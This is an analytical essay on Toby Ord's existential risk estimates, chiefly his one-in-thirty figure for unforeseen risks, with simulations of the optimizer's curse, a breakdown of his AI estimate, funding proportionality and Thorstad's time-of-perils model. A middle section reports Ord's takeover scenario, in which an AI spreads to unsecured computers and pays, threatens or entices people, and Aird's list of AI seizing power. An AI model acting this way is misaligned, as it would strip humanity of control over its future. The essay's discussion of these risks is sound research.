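The simulated researcher evaluates 100 threats. Their true probabilities follow a power law with a minimum of one in ten million, so small risks are far more common than large ones. Each estimate is off by a random factor, which is within 100 in either direction about 68% of the time. In the median run, the researcher overestimates the top threat by a factor of about 60,000. With ten threats, the factor is about 1,000.

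These numbers are enormous because the errors are much larger than the differences between most of the threats, so the threat ranked first tends to be the one with the largest error. The largest of 100 random errors is typically about two and a half standard deviations above the middle. Since one standard deviation here is two orders of magnitude, that is nearly five orders of magnitude. For ten threats, the largest error is about one and a half standard deviations above the middle, or three orders of magnitude.

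The size of the overestimate depends almost entirely on the size of the errors. The blogger estimated the size of the errors from how widely experts' estimates vary, and found that reducing the standard deviation from two orders of magnitude to one makes the overestimate about 100 times smaller. The blogger also calls the power law "a little dodgy" and admits that nobody can check the model against true extinction probabilities. The effect is probably also weaker if the researcher makes similar mistakes about every threat. In some extreme combinations of settings, the researcher underestimates the top threat.

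I don't think the curse applies directly to Ord's estimate for unforeseen risks. His list needed an entry for them whatever number he gave it, so he didn't pick this estimate from many for being the most alarming, which would have favored one with a large error. The estimate could still be badly wrong, but the curse isn't a reason to expect it to be too high.

The curse could still affect the estimate for unforeseen risks indirectly. The 1930 argument supports a share of the total risk, so an overestimate of the known dangers would carry over. Suppose that Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics are each 1,000 times too high and his other named risks are right. The known risks then total about 2.3%. If the ratio of unforeseen to known risks stays the same as in his table, the unforeseen risks fall to about 0.5%, or one in 200. That correction is much smaller than the one the simulation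 gives for a top-ranked threat, but it would still put the estimate outside Ord's factor of three.

### Ord's defence

Arden Koehler raised the general objection when Ord spoke with Wiblin and colleagues. She asked whether people who are very uncertain should start with a low probability and move away from it only if the evidence is strong. Ord replied that this convention is useful in science, where it guards against false positives, but that it is "just not how rationality behaves". A very low starting probability is also a claim about the world, and he saw no reason to put the whole burden of proof on the other side. He preferred to start from a realistic impression and accept that, with so little evidence, reasonable people would reach different numbers.

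Ord also described his figure for AI as an average over a broad range of possible risk levels. The same approach makes one in thirty easier to defend than it first seems. Someone who is 90% sure that unforeseen risks are negligible, but thinks there is a 10% chance that they are as high as one in three, should estimate the risk at about one in thirty. A sceptic can answer that 10% is far too high a probability for such an extreme risk level, and averaging does not settle that disagreement.

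Koehler then pointed out that if uncertainty is a reason to worry, people should worry most about things they have not thought of. Wiblin said the argument would then prove too much, because it would imply that everyone should work on whatever they knew least about. Ord agreed. He said he would be much less concerned about AI without the specific arguments that it is dangerous, such as the argument that intelligence helped give humans power over other species.

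This concession weakens the estimate for unforeseen risks more than any other in the table, because no specific argument of that kind is available for them. Ord compared the difficulty to explaining how people choose a few hypotheses to test from the countless ones they could have stated, which is an unsolved problem in the philosophy of science. He accepted that someone could develop the objection that his reasoning proves too much, and he thought it would be interesting to explore.

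## How does it compare with Ord's estimate for AI, and what follows for action?

Ord's one in ten for AI is three times his one in thirty for unforeseen risks, and it is much easier to argue with. He explained to Wiblin and colleagues that it has two parts. He saw about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity within the century, and about a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future:

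0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Ord based the 50% on surveys in which both AI experts and the public gave roughly that figure, and on his own knowledge of the field. He based the 20% on the experience of researchers trying to align AI with human values, who were finding it extremely difficult and were not very hopeful.

Ord argued that if intelligence gave humans their power over other species, a more intelligent system with its own goals could take that power from them. He imagined such a system spreading to millions of unsecured computers, then paying, threatening or enticing people to act for it, much as Hitler and Stalin gained power by manipulating others. He did not claim that it would kill everyone, but people who survived only to serve its purposes would still have lost their future.

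Because the AI estimate rests on a mechanism, people can work out what evidence would change it. Ord said he would be much less worried if advanced AI only answered questions and nobody could or would turn it into an agent, a system that acts to achieve goals. No similar finding could lower the estimate for unforeseen risks. Anyone can write one in thirty as a product, say a one-in-three chance of some terrible invention times a one-in-ten chance that it ends humanity's potential, but nobody has a survey or an argument to support either number.

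### The AI estimate in late 2026

The 50% chance of AI "more intelligent than humanity" now looks too low. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. That leaves about a 10% chance that it takes longer, and so roughly a 90% chance that it arrives within a century. In July he told Wiblin (2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*) that the upper end was beyond 100 years, which makes the chance slightly lower. By "transformative" he means AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The two thresholds differ, but they are close enough to make 50% hard to defend.

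As an illustration, suppose the first factor rises to 90% and the second stays the same:

0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

AI risk would then be 18%, more than five times the estimate for unforeseen risks. This is not Ord's own figure, and the second factor may have changed too. In his February 2024 talk, Ord saw evidence in both directions. Language models are not inherently agents, and they were trained on so much human writing that the problem is now making them care about human values rather than teaching them about those values. But the largest technology companies had started racing each other.

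Some researchers are now far more pessimistic than Ord was in 2020. Irving puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026). An Anthropic safety researcher gave more than 10% within ten years (*More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, Tom's Hardware, 2026). Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, suggested in November that AI may try to take over within three years (Gibbs, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, 2026). By contrast, the superforecasters of 2022 put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. The disagreement about AI is easier to follow because people can discuss a mechanism, but they still disagree.

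### What counts as "unaligned AI"?

In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird points out that Ord never states exactly which catastrophes his AI estimate covers. Aird lists five possibilities:

- An AI system is not trying to do what its operators want, and may seize power for its own ends.
- It is trying to do what they want, but makes a catastrophic mistake.
- It successfully serves its operators, who are malicious or hungry for power.
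- It follows the values people think they have, which differ from the ones they really have or ought to have.
- It is not an agent, but has dangerous side effects, such as upsetting the strategies that prevent nuclear war.

Ord concentrates on AI seizing control, the possibility he considers most plausible. He also mentions a slow handover of power to AI and the deliberate misuse of powerful systems, but calls these "other threats". Aird therefore sees three ways to read Ord's one-in-ten estimate for AI. It could cover all five possibilities, or only some of them, in which case the rest could be either negligible or substantial but without an estimate of their own. If it covers only some, Aird thinks AI may warrant even more worry than the one in ten suggests.

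The reading also determines how to classify an unexpected kind of AI catastrophe. On A, it would count towards the AI row however surprising it was, while on B or C it could count as unforeseen. The row's name suggests a reasonable compromise, which is to count a catastrophe under AI if an AI system was pursuing something people did not want. If a system instead helped someone, as instructed, to invent a weapon that nobody had imagined, the weapon would be an unforeseen danger, although on A it might still count as misuse of AI.

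Moving the boundary between AI risk and unforeseen risk changes the smaller estimate proportionally more. If one percentage point of the unforeseen risk belongs under AI, the AI estimate rises from 10% to 11%, while the unforeseen estimate falls from 3.3% to 2.3%. The AI estimate is then nearly five times the unforeseen estimate, up from three times.

### Would AI make unforeseen risks larger or smaller?

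In *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, Dickens considers several reasons why unforeseen risks might matter less than he thinks, but finds only the one about AI compelling. He argues that superintelligent AI could change who controls the future, while unknown dangers arguably could not. A friendly superintelligence might also remove nearly all other risks, including those nobody has identified. He is not confident in either point, because something may matter even more than who controls the future, and later technology may create dangers that even a superintelligence could not foresee or prevent.

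The point about control helps explain why AI is dangerous, but it doesn't make an AI catastrophe worse than other existential catastrophes. Extinction from an unknown cause would end human control just as completely. The point about friendly AI is stronger, because an unforeseen danger would have to strike before friendly AI arrived or get past it afterwards.

AI could also bring unforeseen dangers sooner. Ord noted in 2024 that biologists knew the structures of about 50,000 proteins when he wrote *The Precipice*, and that DeepMind's AlphaFold had since raised the number to 200 million. He warned that such rapid progress in biology "may open up new risks at a faster rate", leaving less time to respond. In the July 2026 interview, he added that if five years of AI progress happened in one, it could skip the smaller failures that normally teach people to be careful, as they did with cars and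 guns. He was talking about the dangers of AI itself, but the same problem would apply to technologies that AI invents.

Ord thinks a runaway explosion in AI capabilities is credible but not likely. He also thinks a superintelligent system might need between six months and 20 years to gain the practical experience for senior jobs, which could delay its effects on the rest of the world.

The unforeseen risk depends heavily on what AI does, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that Ord's one in thirty builds up evenly from 2020 to 2120 and that transformative AI arrives in 2038. If the AI removed all further danger, only the first 18 years would carry unforeseen risk, which would total about one in 160. If it instead doubled the pace of research and did nothing for safety, people would have 182 years' worth of new technology by 2120, and the risk would be about one in 17. Ord thought in 2020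 that there was an even chance of superhuman AI this century, so his estimate may allow for both kinds of future.

Ord has not settled the question with a new number. In his 2024 talk he said that none of his figures for the four risks he reviewed had "moved that far". He thought climate risk was down and nuclear risk was up, with no clear direction for pandemics or AI. For climate change he could cite a measurement, because scientists had narrowed the range of likely warming if carbon dioxide doubled, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made the worst cases less likely. The talk left out unforeseen risks, which have no comparable quantity to measure. The 2026 essay and interview concentrate on when AI will arrive and how people should prepare for it.

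### What can anyone do about an unidentified danger?

Ord writes in *The Precipice* that people cannot work on unforeseen risks directly, but may lower them through broader efforts "to create a world that takes its future seriously". Aird's suggestions include better decision-making in institutions and research into which global problems deserve priority. Ord's policy recommendations include scanning the horizon for new risks. Pamlin and Armstrong propose sensors that detect trouble early, better risk assessment and more global coordination.

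Dickens separates dangers that are already possible from those that need future technology. More thinking might uncover the first kind, but he doubts it would help much with the second. The 2024 warning about mirror life is a hopeful counterexample, since scientists recognised the danger while the technology was probably still decades away.

Deciding how much to spend is harder. Ord proposes a Principle of Proportionality, under which the world should divide its resources among risks in proportion to how much each adds to the total risk. The principle applies when the risks are equally easy to reduce, or when nobody can compare how easy they are to reduce. On his figures, AI would get about $53 of every $100, engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks about $18 each, and nuclear war about 50 cents.

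The rule follows if each doubling of spending removes the same fraction of any risk. Spending x on a risk of size p then brings a benefit of

p × k × log x,

where k measures tractability. An extra dollar brings a benefit of p × k / x. The best division makes this equal for every risk, because otherwise moving a dollar would do more good. If k is also the same for every risk, x must be proportional to p.

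The red team that reviewed this chapter of the book objected that Ord never justifies the principle. He credits it to Owen Cotton-Barratt, but they found only a conjecture in what they took to be the original article. They also doubted that tractability is as unknown as the principle assumes. Scientists understand biological risks fairly well, and much of the remaining work is engineering and policy, whereas nobody has a precise account of how AI would go wrong.

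Their objection is strongest for unforeseen risks. If people cannot work on these risks directly, then Ord does have some idea of how tractable they are. Suppose a given effort would cut unforeseen risk by only a fifth of the percentage by which it would cut any other risk. The amount of the $100 that goes to unforeseen risks would then fall from about $18 to $4.

Ord's rule also conflicts with his 2020 remark to Wiblin and colleagues that people should not act very differently if AI risk is 2% rather than 10%. Under the rule, lowering the estimate to 2% would cut AI's share from $53 to $18, and unforeseen risks and engineered pandemics would get about $30 each. His remark makes more sense as a claim about the present, when the world spends so little on AI risk that either estimate would justify spending more.

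There is a good case against giving unforeseen risks their own budget. If better institutions reduced every risk in Ord's table by 1%, the sum of the risks would fall by about 0.19 percentage points, with only 0.03 of that coming from unforeseen risks. A project that reduced AI risk alone by 1% would lower the sum by 0.10 points. The broad project reduces risk more even if unforeseen risks are excluded, so the case for it depends mainly on dangers people already know about.

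The red team suggested putting less weight on probabilities and more on resilience, so that humanity could survive and recover from whatever happens. They compared this to the lesson of the 2008 financial crisis, when banks had exposed themselves heavily to events they thought unlikely. They would protect food, water, medicine and shelter so that some people survive, and energy, building materials and knowledge so that the survivors can rebuild. Once resilience reached an acceptable level, they would turn to specific risks. They admitted that the approach is brutal, because it accepts the deaths of part of the population.

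Resilience has an advantage against unforeseen risks, because stored food is useful whatever destroyed the harvest. But it does little against a technology that kills everyone or a tyranny that controls the survivors, and Ord's category includes both. Resilience also matters less if humanity would probably recover anyway. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that civilisation has arisen independently more than five times, which makes a permanent collapse hard to imagine. Wiblin replied that there has been only one industrial revolution.

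### What if the risk never goes away?

The value of reducing unforeseen risks this century also depends on what happens in later ones. If the risk stays at one in 30 every century, the chance of surviving it is

(29/30)^10 ≈ 71% over ten centuries, and

(29/30)^100 ≈ 3% over a hundred.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, builds on a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. If each century is worth v and the risk per century is always r, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r, or 29 centuries' worth at one in thirty. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v, whatever r is. Eliminating unforeseen risk throughout this century would therefore gain only one century's worth of value, because the risk returns in full in the next.

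The gain is much larger if the risk soon falls for good, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. Leaving all other risks aside, a 10% cut in this century's unforeseen risk is worth a tenth of a century if the risk stays at one in thirty forever. If the risk instead falls permanently to one in 1,000 after two centuries, Thorstad's formula gives about 3.2 centuries, more than thirty times as much.

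Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false. If new technology causes today's high risk, more powerful technology could make later centuries even more dangerous. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad thinks he gives too little detail about how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk so much. This doubt seems especially serious for unforeseen risks, because new inventions can keep creating problems even though people may solve the known ones. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period by managing every other risk, as Dickens's friendly superintelligence might.

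Under the model, work with lasting effects is also worth more. Halving the unforeseen risk in this century alone is worth half a century, while halving it in every century is worth thirty centuries. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today could still be reducing risk millions of years from now, but they would not need to last that long to be worth building, since eliminating the risk for ten centuries would gain ten times as much as for one.
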